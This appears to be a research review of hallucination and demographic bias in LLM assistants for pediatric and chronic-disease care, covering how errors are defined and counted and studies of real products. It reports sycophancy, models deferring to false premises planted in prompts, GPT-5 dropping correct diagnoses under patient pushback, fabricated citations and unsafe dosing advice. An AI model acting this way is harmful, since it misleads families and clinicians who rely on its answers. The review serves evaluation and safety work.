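# Hallucination and demographic bias in large language model assistants for pediatric and chronic-disease care

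## The assistants, the care settings and the two risks

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces answers by predicting what text should come next. Companies and hospitals use these models to build assistants that answer questions, draft text or give advice. Parents ask the assistants about a child's fever, people with diabetes or asthma consult them between appointments, and clinicians use them to write notes and think through a diagnosis.

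Two risks hold back wider adoption of these assistants. An assistant sometimes invents medical information, or attaches true information to the wrong patient or drug. Its advice or accuracy may also differ between groups of patients for no clinical reason. Both risks are harder to judge in pediatric and chronic-disease care than in much of the rest of medicine.

### How a fluent answer can be false

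During training, the program takes a passage of text, computes a probability for each word that might come next, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the word that did come next becomes more probable. It repeats this across a very large amount of text. To answer a question, it produces one word or part of a word, adds that to the text so far, and predicts again. This basic process doesn't look up the answer in a store of verified facts, although many products now add a look-up step.

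A language model learns to write correct prose more easily than to state correct facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute the difference to repetition. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur everywhere, so a model learns them well, but it can reproduce an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, only if the training text contained it often enough. For a simplified setting, they prove that after the first stage of training a model will state falsehoods at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appeared exactly once, at least about a fifth of the model's statements about birthdays should be wrong, even if the text contained no errors. Later training lowers the rate, so the result explains where the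 errors come from but does not predict how often a finished product will make them.

Many documents contain dosing instructions in the same form (drug, number, unit, interval), but very few may give the right number for an uncommon drug in a newborn. A model can therefore write a correctly formatted instruction with the wrong number, and a worried reader sees the format but not the error.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, ordinary accuracy scoring gives it 0.3 points on average for answering and nothing for declining, so developers who choose between models by such scores favor the ones that always answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises the expected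 score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Most clinicians would presumably want a higher threshold for a child's dose.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. This makes the models more helpful, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes a side effect called sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user. A parent who writes "it's just teething, isn't it?" may therefore get agreement where a nurse would have asked about the baby's temperature.

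### Who reads the output

It makes sense to sort assistants by who reads their answers first, because that person has the best chance of catching a mistake.

The person reading a general chatbot's answers is the patient or a caregiver, meaning a parent or other person who looks after the patient and often asks on the patient's behalf. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, point out that in other fields users often know enough to notice a false answer, whereas patients may lack the expertise to assess medical advice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced a health service inside ChatGPT, describes the service as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that self-diagnosis is one of the reasons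 people use chatbots, so safety assessments have to consider how people actually use a product.

Adults in the United States can now link their medical records to ChatGPT and let it use them in any conversation, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Linked records can make answers more relevant, but they also create a new source of error in pediatrics. When a parent who has linked their own record asks about a child, the model has to avoid confusing the two patients' information.

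A hospital that builds its own advice service for the same readers chooses the documents the model draws on, sets the rules and can have its own doctors check a sample of conversations. The service may still not have access to the patient's history. *Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Xiaoyi, which offers guidance to caregivers in China without any connection to hospital records.

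In decision support, a clinician reads the assistant's output. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (Huang, Tse and colleagues, 2026) collects uses that include listing possible diagnoses for children in intensive care and helping to time heart surgery. Clinicians have the training to challenge the output and can usually examine the patient. But they are also short of time, and a plausible suggestion from a machine may narrow the diagnoses they consider.

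Drafting tools write text that a clinician is supposed to check. Ambient scribes turn the recorded conversation of a visit into a clinical note, and other tools draft replies to patients' messages or instructions for care at home. An error the clinician misses enters the record or reaches the family with the clinician's authority behind it. Huang and colleagues observe that hospitals increasingly use administrative drafting, while pediatric research has concentrated on diagnosis. They class this drafting as lower in risk than decision support, which seems right for an appointment letter but is less convincing for discharge instructions that contain a dose.

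One product can serve several of these purposes. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that Boston Children's Hospital opened to its staff inside a system built to meet American health-privacy law. Clinicians asked for access so they could write notes and patient letters, and some wanted help with clinical decisions. A hospital that approves a chatbot has in practice approved all of these uses unless it rules some out.

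### Why children are a hard case

An adult dose is often a fixed number of tablets. A child's dose usually depends on weight, and sometimes also on age, because young bodies absorb and clear drugs differently. If a drug is given at 10 milligrams per kilogram, an 8-kilogram baby needs 80 milligrams and a 32-kilogram child needs 320. The caregiver then has to convert milligrams into millilitres of a syrup that may come in more than one strength. An answer that is right about the drug can still lead to harm if the weight is outdated, the arithmetic is wrong or the caregiver uses the wrong strength of syrup.

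Normal ranges and milestones also depend on age. A resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is normal in a young infant but worrying in a teenager. Not walking is normal at ten months but needs an assessment at two years. An assistant that does not know the child's age cannot interpret either fact, and an answer about children in general may be wrong for that child.

A caregiver often describes the illness on the patient's behalf. Young children frequently cannot put their symptoms into words, as Wei and colleagues note, so caregivers must recognize the illness and decide whether to seek care, often while anxious. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (Gasparini, Gobbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way relationship between clinician, caregiver and child. The caregiver reports the symptoms and medical history, then carries out the instructions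 at home. Misunderstandings can arise at either step, and the caregiver's language, stress and familiarity with medical terms affect both. An older child may also need an explanation, at a different level from the parent's.

Finally, pediatric datasets are typically much smaller than adult ones, and strict rules on consent and privacy limit the sharing of children's records. Huang and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on adult material may produce output that fits adults better than children. Adding more pediatric data would only partly solve this, since pediatric patients range from premature babies to seventeen-year-olds, and data from school-age children is of little help with newborns.

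### Why long-term illness is a hard case

Diabetes, asthma, epilepsy and heart disease require years of management. *Using Large Language Models for Chronic Disease Management Tasks* (Serugunda, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) lists the tasks involved as monitoring, regular check-ups, taking medication as prescribed, changing daily habits and coordination between care providers. Much of this work happens at home, and health services struggle to staff it, so a large part of an assistant's appeal is that it is always available.

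People with long-term illness often take several drugs at once. A common anti-inflammatory painkiller is a reasonable suggestion for many adults with a sore back, but it can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease who also takes blood-pressure tablets. The assistant needs the patient's full list of drugs and conditions to answer correctly, but the patient may not realize that a question about a painkiller requires it.

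Linking the medical record to an assistant helps only if the record is current. Years of care leave superseded plans, old test results and discontinued prescriptions in the record. OpenAI warns users that a medication may remain listed after they have stopped taking it. A model that repeats such an entry matches its source but still gives the patient bad advice. Changes of plan made by telephone or by a specialist at another hospital may never reach the record.

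Repeated use also raises the risk of encountering a serious error. If one answer in a hundred contains such an error and the errors are independent, someone who asks a hundred questions over a year has about a 63% chance of encountering at least one. Real errors are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake or consistently avoid it, but frequent use without a clinician present still makes a small error rate a practical concern. Many experienced patients have some protection because they know their own illness well enough to notice an odd answer, but a family in the first month after a diagnosis does not yet have that knowledge.

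Chronic illness in childhood combines all these difficulties. The dose has to change as the child grows, the care plan changes with each stage of development, and responsibility passes gradually from the parent to a teenager who may start using the assistant without a parent.

### Four failures and an example of each

Consider an invented patient, Nora, who is six and has asthma.

A hallucination is a statement that an LLM presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. For example, Nora's father asks an assistant to explain a letter from the clinic, and the explanation includes advice, which is not in the letter, to stop her preventive inhaler over the summer. An unsupported statement is a hallucination even if it happens to be true, as may be the case when a scribe adds "chest clear" to the note of a visit at which the doctor never listened to Nora's chest.

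A mix-up is a hallucination that attaches real information to the wrong patient, drug, date, age group or condition. For example, Nora's brother comes along to her visit, and the drafted note lists his penicillin allergy under her name. Mix-ups are probably harder to spot than pure inventions, because each detail looks familiar to someone who knows the family.

An omission is clinically important information that an answer or summary leaves out. For example, a summary of Nora's hospital discharge letter covers her inhaler technique and next appointment date but leaves out the instruction to return urgently if she needs her reliever inhaler more often than every four hours. Some researchers treat omission as a type of hallucination. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review that does so, notes that leaving out a safety-critical fact may do as much harm as making one up. Keeping the terms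 separate is useful in practice because a reader can check a suspicious sentence against the source, but may have no reason to suspect an omission and can find it only by reading the original.

Demographic bias is a clinically unjustified difference between patient groups in an assistant's advice or error rate. For example, two fathers might describe a child's wheezing at night in the same words, but one adds that his family has no private insurance. The assistant would show bias if it advised him to wait until morning and sent the other father to the emergency department.

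### Two forms of demographic bias

In the insurance example, the medical facts stay the same, but the advice changes with the patient's stated circumstances. This bias plausibly comes from the training text, which contains its writers' prejudices and records of unequal care. Not every such change is bias. A teenager's sex should affect the assessment of abdominal pain, because pregnancy is one possible cause. Insurance may properly affect which clinic an assistant suggests, but it has no bearing on how urgently a child who struggles to breathe needs to be seen.

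Errors can also be more frequent for one group, even when the model has no information about who is asking. A model trained mostly on pictures of rashes on light skin may misread a rash on dark skin, and one trained mostly on English text may give poorer answers in another language. Huang and colleagues fear that models will perform worse on children, which would be the same kind of disparity, based on age.

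An overall average can easily hide this form of bias. If an assistant is right 97% of the time for a group that makes up nine in ten users, and only 77% of the time for everyone else, it can still answer 95% of all questions correctly. To find the gap, a hospital would have to count errors separately for each group, with enough cases from the smaller group to estimate its error rate.

An assistant can have either fault without the other. It might give the same advice whatever name, race or income a prompt contains, yet fail more often on questions in Spanish. Or it might answer exam questions equally accurately across languages, yet recommend less care for patients who mention that they are homeless. Passing a test for one fault is therefore no evidence about the other. The faults also need different repairs, because better data for a poorly served group will not by itself stop a model from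 reacting to an irrelevant detail.

### The question for an adopter

An assistant's safety can be judged only for a specific use, group of users and review arrangement, and in comparison with the care those users would otherwise get.

When a mother asks an assistant about her baby's fever at two in the morning, her alternatives may be a search engine, a long wait on a telephone line or a drive to a distant hospital. Nobody will check the assistant's answer before she acts on it. Even a flawed assistant might help her more than a search engine would, though less than a nurse on the telephone. In a diabetes clinic that uses the same model to draft replies to patients, a nurse reads each draft and would otherwise write the reply unaided. The model's errors matter less there if the nurse catches them, which depends on how much time the clinic allows for reading. Careful reading also uses up some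 of the time the model was meant to save.

The comparison can also differ between families. An assistant could help families more where pediatricians are scarce or no one at the clinic speaks their language, because the care it would supplement is already worse. It may also make the most mistakes for these families.

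## Defining and counting fabricated or mistaken information

Published hallucination rates for medical uses of LLMs range from zero to above 80%. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* includes a study that found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers. The reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for summaries of medical text. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted an invented medical detail in every prompt and reported rates of up to 82% in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*.

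Differences between models explain only part of this range. One model can score near both ends depending on how evaluators measure hallucination, so a rate is hard to use without knowing the method. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reported a hallucination rate on medical questions of 1.6% for GPT-5 and 15.8% for the older GPT-4o. But when Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the planted-detail test in *New Model, Old Risks?*, GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

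### What counts as unsupported

A doctor may paraphrase a patient's words in clinical terms, for example by recording burning pain after meals as "postprandial epigastric pain". An evaluator who counts every term that wasn't spoken during the visit as fabricated will wrongly mark many errors in a competent note.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how the definition of a hallucination affects the count. They had an LLM write notes from 100 anonymized consultations and used an LLM as a judge to compare each claim with the conversation. They first told the judge to label as a hallucination anything the speakers had not directly stated, and the average rate was 35.2%. They then told it to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and gave it reference material on medical terms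 and drugs. The rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

One example is a man with stomach pain who takes Zestril for blood pressure and has used ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The strict judge rejected "lisinopril", the generic name for Zestril. It also rejected a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease because the doctor never named it, although the doctor stopped the ibuprofen and ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. The judge rejected an invented family history of colorectal cancer and an invented allergy to sulfonamides under both sets of instructions (the patient's real allergy was to penicillin).

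The looser rule allows some doubtful statements. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, though nobody in the conversation mentioned them. This is uncomfortably close to the unsupported "chest clear" in Nora's note. The sample note also gives the man a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, but he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. That makes 15 pack-years only if he smoked a pack a day. In a child's note, the equivalent might be "immunizations up to date" when nobody asked about immunizations.

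The strict figure is clearly too high as a measure of dangerous errors, but 9% may be somewhat too low. Vachhani and colleagues work for a company that makes documentation software, so they have an interest in the looser definition. The judge's average also matches that of the human annotators, but this could happen even if they flagged different claims.

Other evaluators use much broader definitions. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had Llama-70B, an open model, write questions and answers from medical textbook passages. They counted irrelevant answers and failures to follow the instructions as hallucinations, along with false statements, and found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 answers (19.7%). The large sample makes the figure precise, but the figure combines false medical statements with badly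 made quiz questions.

Hallucination rates also depend on how unverified references are counted. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions each about orthodontics. Under a permissive definition, which counted any reference they failed to verify, 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%) contained a hallucination. When they counted a reference only if a completed search had found nothing, the rate was 74.2%. The difference comes from 78 answers whose only recorded fault was that a database request had failed, so technical failures in the checking raised the hallucination rate by more than 15 percentage points.

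### Sentences, notes and conversations

The lowest rate for summaries, 1.47%, comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 450 notes, 25 from each of 18 experiments, most of which tested a different way of getting GPT-4 to summarize a mock primary-care consultation. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences.

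Clinicians read whole notes, however, and these averaged about 29 sentences. If errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains no hallucinations is 0.9853^30, or about 64%, which leaves about a 36% chance of at least one. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot with a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence would have a 16% chance of at least one hallucination in a 12-sentence answer and a 59% chance in a conversation of five such answers. A vendor could truthfully report 1.47%, 16% or 59% for the same chatbot, depending on whether it counts sentences, answers or conversations.

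The 36% is an approximation because errors cluster. One experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Without it, the rate drops to roughly 1.1% per sentence, and the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one hallucination drops to about 29%. When several errors fall in the same note, more of the other notes have none. A hospital would get a more reliable figure by counting the affected notes directly than by converting from the per-sentence rate.

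Asgari and colleagues also report an omission rate of 3.45%, which is 1,712 omitted sentences divided by the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The hallucination rate is instead a share of the sentences in the notes. The average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinated sentences, so omissions were about nine times as common. The omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the transcripts are much longer than the notes.

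Clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts produced slightly more hallucinations than the model and fewer omissions. The rates may not apply to a current product in a real clinic, because the consultations were staged, the model is now old, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were testing.

### Grading how much an error matters

The reviewers in this study labelled an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. They rated 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions (286) as major hallucinations (84).

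For major errors the team went a step further and borrowed a method from the safety assessment of medical devices. They estimated how likely the error was and how bad its consequences could be, then combined the two into a risk score. The scale for consequences depends on the number of patients affected as well as the injury:

| Class | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
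| Catastrophic | – | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity |
| Major | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with recovery expected soon; severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected soon; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without quick recovery; significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery; minor upset or inconvenience |
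| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery; minor upset or inconvenience | – |

An error must be much more serious to count as "major" on the consequence scale than under the sentence labels. A note that wrongly tells a family to stop a child's preventive inhaler contains a major error under the sentence labels because it changes management. On the consequence scale, the error's class depends on what the reviewer thinks would happen next, from a bad night to a fatal asthma attack.

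The likelihood scale is harder to defend. Its lowest band is for errors that occur less than 1% of the time, but each experiment had only 25 notes. One affected note is a rate of 4%, and finding no errors in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The "medium" band is also wide, from 10% to 60%. Still, this is more than most evaluators attempt. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

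Counting errors by severity can also change which model looks best. Allaf and Ozcan sorted the 500 answers by how they might affect the actions of a clinician who relied on them. Only 65 answers (13%) contained an error that could alter treatment, such as a confident description of a protocol that does not exist. Far more had faults that would mainly make the answer hard to verify, such as untraceable references. The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of errors that could alter treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and the test was too small to separate any two models on that measure. A buyer who picked the model with the lowest overall rate would mostly have gotten fewer faulty references.

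Allaf and Ozcan set the severity boundaries themselves, and no outside panel checked them. When they tried other boundaries, the overall rate was between 2.1 and 7.9 times the rate of serious errors, so the size of the gap depends partly on their judgment about where to set the boundaries.

### Prompts with a planted falsehood

Omar and colleagues tested whether models would detect false information in a question. They prepared 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or imaging sign, or disease, and had physicians validate them. They ran the cases through six models under three conditions: ordinary settings, a cautionary prompt, and a "temperature" of zero, which makes a model select its most probable words. This produced 5,400 outputs.

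An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). It passed if it expressed doubt or left the detail out. Without the caution, hallucination rates ranged from about 50% to 82%. At ordinary settings, GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 53%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) had the highest.

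Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the caution as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. It lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. In the later test of GPT-5, a cautionary prompt lowered the rate from 65% to under 8%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which suggests that these errors don't come mainly from random word choice.

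The scoring covered only invented details, so it cannot show whether the caution also made models question real but rare ones. This is a concern in pediatrics, where a real diagnosis may have a name that rarely appeared in the model's training data. A model that questioned every unfamiliar term would score very well on this test but frustrate the family of a child with a rare disease.

None of these rates describes ordinary use, because every vignette contained an invented detail. The 66% is the chance that a model accepts such a detail when the question includes one. If one question in 200 did, this failure would affect about one answer in 300. Nobody seems to know the real proportion. Answers to Allaf and Ozcan's questions contained treatment-changing errors 26.7% of the time when the question included a fabrication and 1.8% of the time when it did not. Part of that gap comes from their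 scoring rules, which counted a "fabricated protocol" in an answer only if the question had included a fabrication.

Ordinary questions contain false premises when, for example, a parent mishears the name of a drug or a clinician copies an old mistake into a new note. Such errors usually involve a real term in the wrong place, and a model may handle them better or worse than it handles a made-up disease.

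The test probably measures deference to the user more than medical knowledge. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes models complying with illogical medical requests even though they had the information to object. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, found something similar when patients' accounts contradicted the clinical findings. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its initially correct judgments, and DeepSeek 6%. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but GPT-5 dropped the diagnosis when the patient denied drinking.

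Evaluators can also test for fabrication by withholding information that a model needs. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases when a researcher withheld the medical image that a question depended on, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026).

An answer can pass a planted-detail test by ignoring the invented term, so a pass doesn't show that the model would correct a father who believes his daughter has a nonexistent syndrome. The tests are most useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, under identical conditions. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Omar recommends that hospitals use this kind of stress test to track the failure rate and see "whether that number falls in the next generation", though it rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

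### Small samples

Many medical evaluations use only a few dozen questions, so their error rates are imprecise. For example, a pediatric anesthesia study found 3 errors in 33 answers, or 9.1%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates consistent with that result, runs from about 2% to 24%.

Suppose a second assistant makes no errors on the same number of questions. Its interval runs from 0% to about 11%, which overlaps widely with the first assistant's. If the two were equally reliable and three errors fell at random among their 66 answers, the same assistant would make all three about 24% of the time, so this result is not a good reason to prefer either one.

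The study that found no fabrications in answers to 60 caregiver questions has the same weakness, since its result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of answers, evaluators would need about 370 answers without one.

Reported improvements need the same caution. Asgari and colleagues report that a revised prompt cut major hallucinations by 75%, but the number fell only from four to one across 25 notes. If both prompts were equally likely to produce each of the five hallucinations, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. Major omissions also fell, from 24 to 10, which is harder to attribute to chance.

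A confidence interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, not for a poor definition, an unrepresentative set of prompts or a judge who misses errors.

### Clinicians as judges

Researchers usually have two clinicians score the same answers and report how well their scores agree. The common statistic is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. When nearly all the answers receive the same score, kappa can be low even if the clinicians agree on most of them.

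Colelough and colleagues had two annotators rate the relevance of 2,501 items, and the two ratings differed on only 72. Agreement looks excellent by one version of kappa (0.94) but barely better than chance by another (0.015). Almost 99% of all items received the top score. Two people who gave top scores at that rate without reading the items would agree about 98% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators did. The high agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the annotators could recognize a bad item.

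Rare errors also make agreement between reviewers hard to interpret. Allaf and Ozcan's two coders agreed on all 50 double-checked answers for three kinds of fabrication, but each kind had appeared only three to six times, and Allaf and Ozcan warn against treating this as proof of reliability. It is more informative to count how many of the errors found by one reviewer were also found by the other. If each reviewer finds ten errors and only five are found by both, they have found 15 in total and probably missed about five more, assuming that they worked independently and all the errors were equally easy to spot.

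Clinicians can also agree and be wrong, because they can share an outdated belief or overlook the same omission. Experts often disagree about the right answer, too. Allaf and Ozcan cite an earlier comparison of chatbots with a panel of three orthodontists, whose agreement with one another was only moderate (kappa = 0.49). Allaf and Ozcan tried to avoid this problem by asking about things that do not exist, for which no expert could defend a detailed answer. This method works for invented appliances but not for real clinical questions, such as when a feverish toddler should see a doctor.

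### Automated judges

Clinicians' time is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a second LLM or a set of rules to score answers. An automated judge can read thousands of notes, but its results depend heavily on its instructions, as the drop from 35% to 9% on identical notes shows.

Even a fairly accurate judge overcounts rare errors. Suppose 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the sentences without one. It will flag about 6.3% of all sentences, roughly four times the true rate, and nearly four in five of its flags will be false alarms. Allaf and Ozcan found the same problem with a rule that flagged answers containing suspicious numbers. When they checked the 53 flagged answers, they judged only nine to contain a wrong value.

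Automated judges can also score the wrong thing. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, an automated measure of demographic bias gave scores of 0 or 1 to a model that had failed to produce any answer. It also marked down an answer for mentioning a patient's African descent, which was relevant to the kidney disease in question. Chen and colleagues (2025), who used LLMs both to summarize medical data and to judge the summaries, name another difficulty, position bias, which is the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the comparison.

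Older automated scores, which count the words that a summary shares with a reference text, detect mix-ups poorly. For example, writing "left" instead of "right" changes one word and barely affects the score. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for summaries of stroke procedures. In about 45% of the hallucinations, the model put a blood vessel on the wrong side.

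Automated judging is still an option, and it may be the only affordable way to monitor a busy service. But clinicians should check a random sample of what the judge passed as well as what it flagged, because checking only flagged items would reveal false alarms but not missed errors.

### Running the same question again

An LLM normally chooses each word partly at random, so it can give a safe answer to a question one time and a dangerous answer the next. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it. Ten runs reduce that chance to about 11%. Repeated runs also show how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, which is the noise floor for tests of bias.

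Allaf and Ozcan set the temperature to zero but caution that this does not guarantee identical answers, because they did not supply a seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. Some evaluators assume that one run at this temperature is enough. Families also use products at the company's chosen settings, which may produce more variable answers than the test settings.

Twenty runs of ten questions produce 200 answers but cover only ten clinical situations. Answers from different models to the same questions can be almost as repetitive as repeated runs of one model. In Allaf and Ozcan's test, treatment-changing errors were heavily concentrated on the same questions across all five models, so the 500 answers carry much less information about such errors than answers to 500 separate questions would.

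A model that always gives the same answer may be consistently wrong. Shen and colleagues tested a compressed model, which stores its internal numbers less precisely to run on cheaper hardware. When they added distractions to a test of clinical priorities, it changed its judgments less often than any other model. But on a separate test, it recovered so little of the clinical information from cluttered cases that the researchers interpreted its stability as a sign of failure.

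## How often answers about children are wrong

How often an assistant is wrong about children depends heavily on the task. In December 2025, five assistants answered parents' common questions about anesthesia, and about 2% of the answers were unsafe. A few months earlier, six assistants recommended antibiotic doses for two children and a young adult with failing kidneys, and their answers scored an average of 63% for agreement with the published literature.

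The newest models named in these studies came out in 2025, and several are older. Families may have better products now, but newer models may not make fewer errors of every type. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o when a question contained an invented detail.

### Common questions from parents

In *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*, Pu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 33 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity on December 14, 2025. They drew the questions from patient-education materials and Google search data and used each product's default settings. Two pediatric anesthesiologists graded the answers without knowing which product each came from.

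The graders rated 91% to 100% of each product's answers as accurate, though not always complete. They found no hallucinations in Gemini's answers, one in Copilot's, two in ChatGPT's and three each in DeepSeek's and Perplexity's, so the rates ranged from 0% to 9.1%. With only 33 answers per product, chance could easily explain these differences. The pooled rate, 9 of 165 answers (5.5%), is a better guide to how the products performed as a group.

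The definition of a hallucination was broad, covering unsuitable references, unsupported numbers, irrelevant content and advice that departed markedly from guidelines. The graders scored safety separately and found three unsafe answers, one each from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

Pu and colleagues describe one dangerous answer from Perplexity. Asked whether breastfeeding should stop before anesthesia, it displayed a prominent "no" and gave the correct fasting times further down. The researchers suspect that the model confused fasting with weaning. "No" is a reasonable answer to a question about weaning, since a mother can continue breastfeeding after her baby's operation. But the baby must go without milk for some hours beforehand, because anesthesia suppresses the reflexes that keep stomach contents out of the lungs, and a baby who inhales milk can die.

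A parent who reads only the first word of the answer might feed the baby on the way to the hospital. The staff will probably delay the operation if the parent mentions the feed, but if nobody asks, the baby goes under anesthesia with a full stomach. An evaluator who counted errors by sentence would find one bad sentence among many good ones and miss that a hurried parent was most likely to read the bad one.

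### Real citations and unsafe advice

Hypospadias is a condition present from birth in which the opening of a boy's urethra is on the underside of the penis. Surgeons repair it, usually in early childhood, and parents have many questions before and after. Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, asked 34 caregivers to choose the most important of 40 questions. In April 2025 they asked five free assistants the top ten.

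Two researchers then checked whether each cited source existed. Separately, eight pediatric urology clinicians graded all 50 answers for safety without knowing where they came from. Each clinician could flag an answer as a mild, moderate or severe risk, so one answer could receive several flags.

| Assistant | Citations | Fabricated citations | Severe flags | All safety flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
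| OpenEvidence | 47 | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

OpenEvidence, a product marketed to clinicians, cited only real papers but received more than half of the severe flags. DeepSeek fabricated a third of its citations and received no severe flags. Gemini had no fabricated citations or severe flags, although most of its citations named a guideline without enough detail to look it up. Five products are too few to show that accurate citations and safe advice are unrelated in general, but these results are a good reason not to accept a vendor's citation record as evidence of safety.

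An answer can cite a real paper that doesn't apply to the child in question. When asked about success rates, OpenEvidence gave a reoperation rate of 51.8% without mentioning that the figure came from complex repeat operations. The parents of a boy awaiting a simple first repair would get a badly mistaken idea of his chances, and checking that the cited paper exists would not reveal the mistake.

OpenEvidence also recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for the milder form of the condition, although European guidelines reserve it for particular cases, mostly more severe ones. When asked what to do about trouble urinating after the operation, it listed possible diagnoses but did not treat the problem as a potential emergency, such as a blocked catheter. ChatGPT-4o suggested leaving a catheter in for about 24 weeks, although the guidelines give a few weeks at most. Zhipu Qingyan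 recommended routine X-ray studies of the urethra at three and six months, which are invasive and expose the child to radiation.

The nine severe flags were on five of the 50 answers (10%), and more than one clinician spotted the problem in four of those five. The 10% rate is well above the 2% in the anesthesia study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the hypospadias study tested older models, three of its ten questions were high-risk, and eight reviewers will usually find more problems than two.

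### Invented findings and advice meant for other patients

In children with cerebral palsy, the thigh bone can gradually slip out of the hip socket, so doctors monitor the hips with X-rays for years. In early 2026, Kamgaing Wappi, Cheng and colleagues gave 15 such X-rays, along with questions a parent might ask, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which all dated from 2024 (*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, 2026).

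Claude reported artificial joints in both hips in five of the 13 images taken before children had surgery. Gemini reported surgical clips in an image that contained none. Kamgaing Wappi and colleagues think the likely cause is training on mostly adult X-rays, in which hip replacements and metal hardware are common. They asked seven questions about each image but gave no overall accuracy rate, so the proportion of wrong answers is unknown.

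The treatment advice had a different fault. Surgeons choose a treatment partly by the migration percentage, the share of the ball of the hip joint that lies outside the socket. The models did not measure it, and they tended to list the same range of operations however far the hip had slipped, from lengthening a tight muscle to removing the top of the thigh bone. Such a list is accurate about cerebral palsy in general, but it could terrify the parents of a child whose hips are nearly normal.

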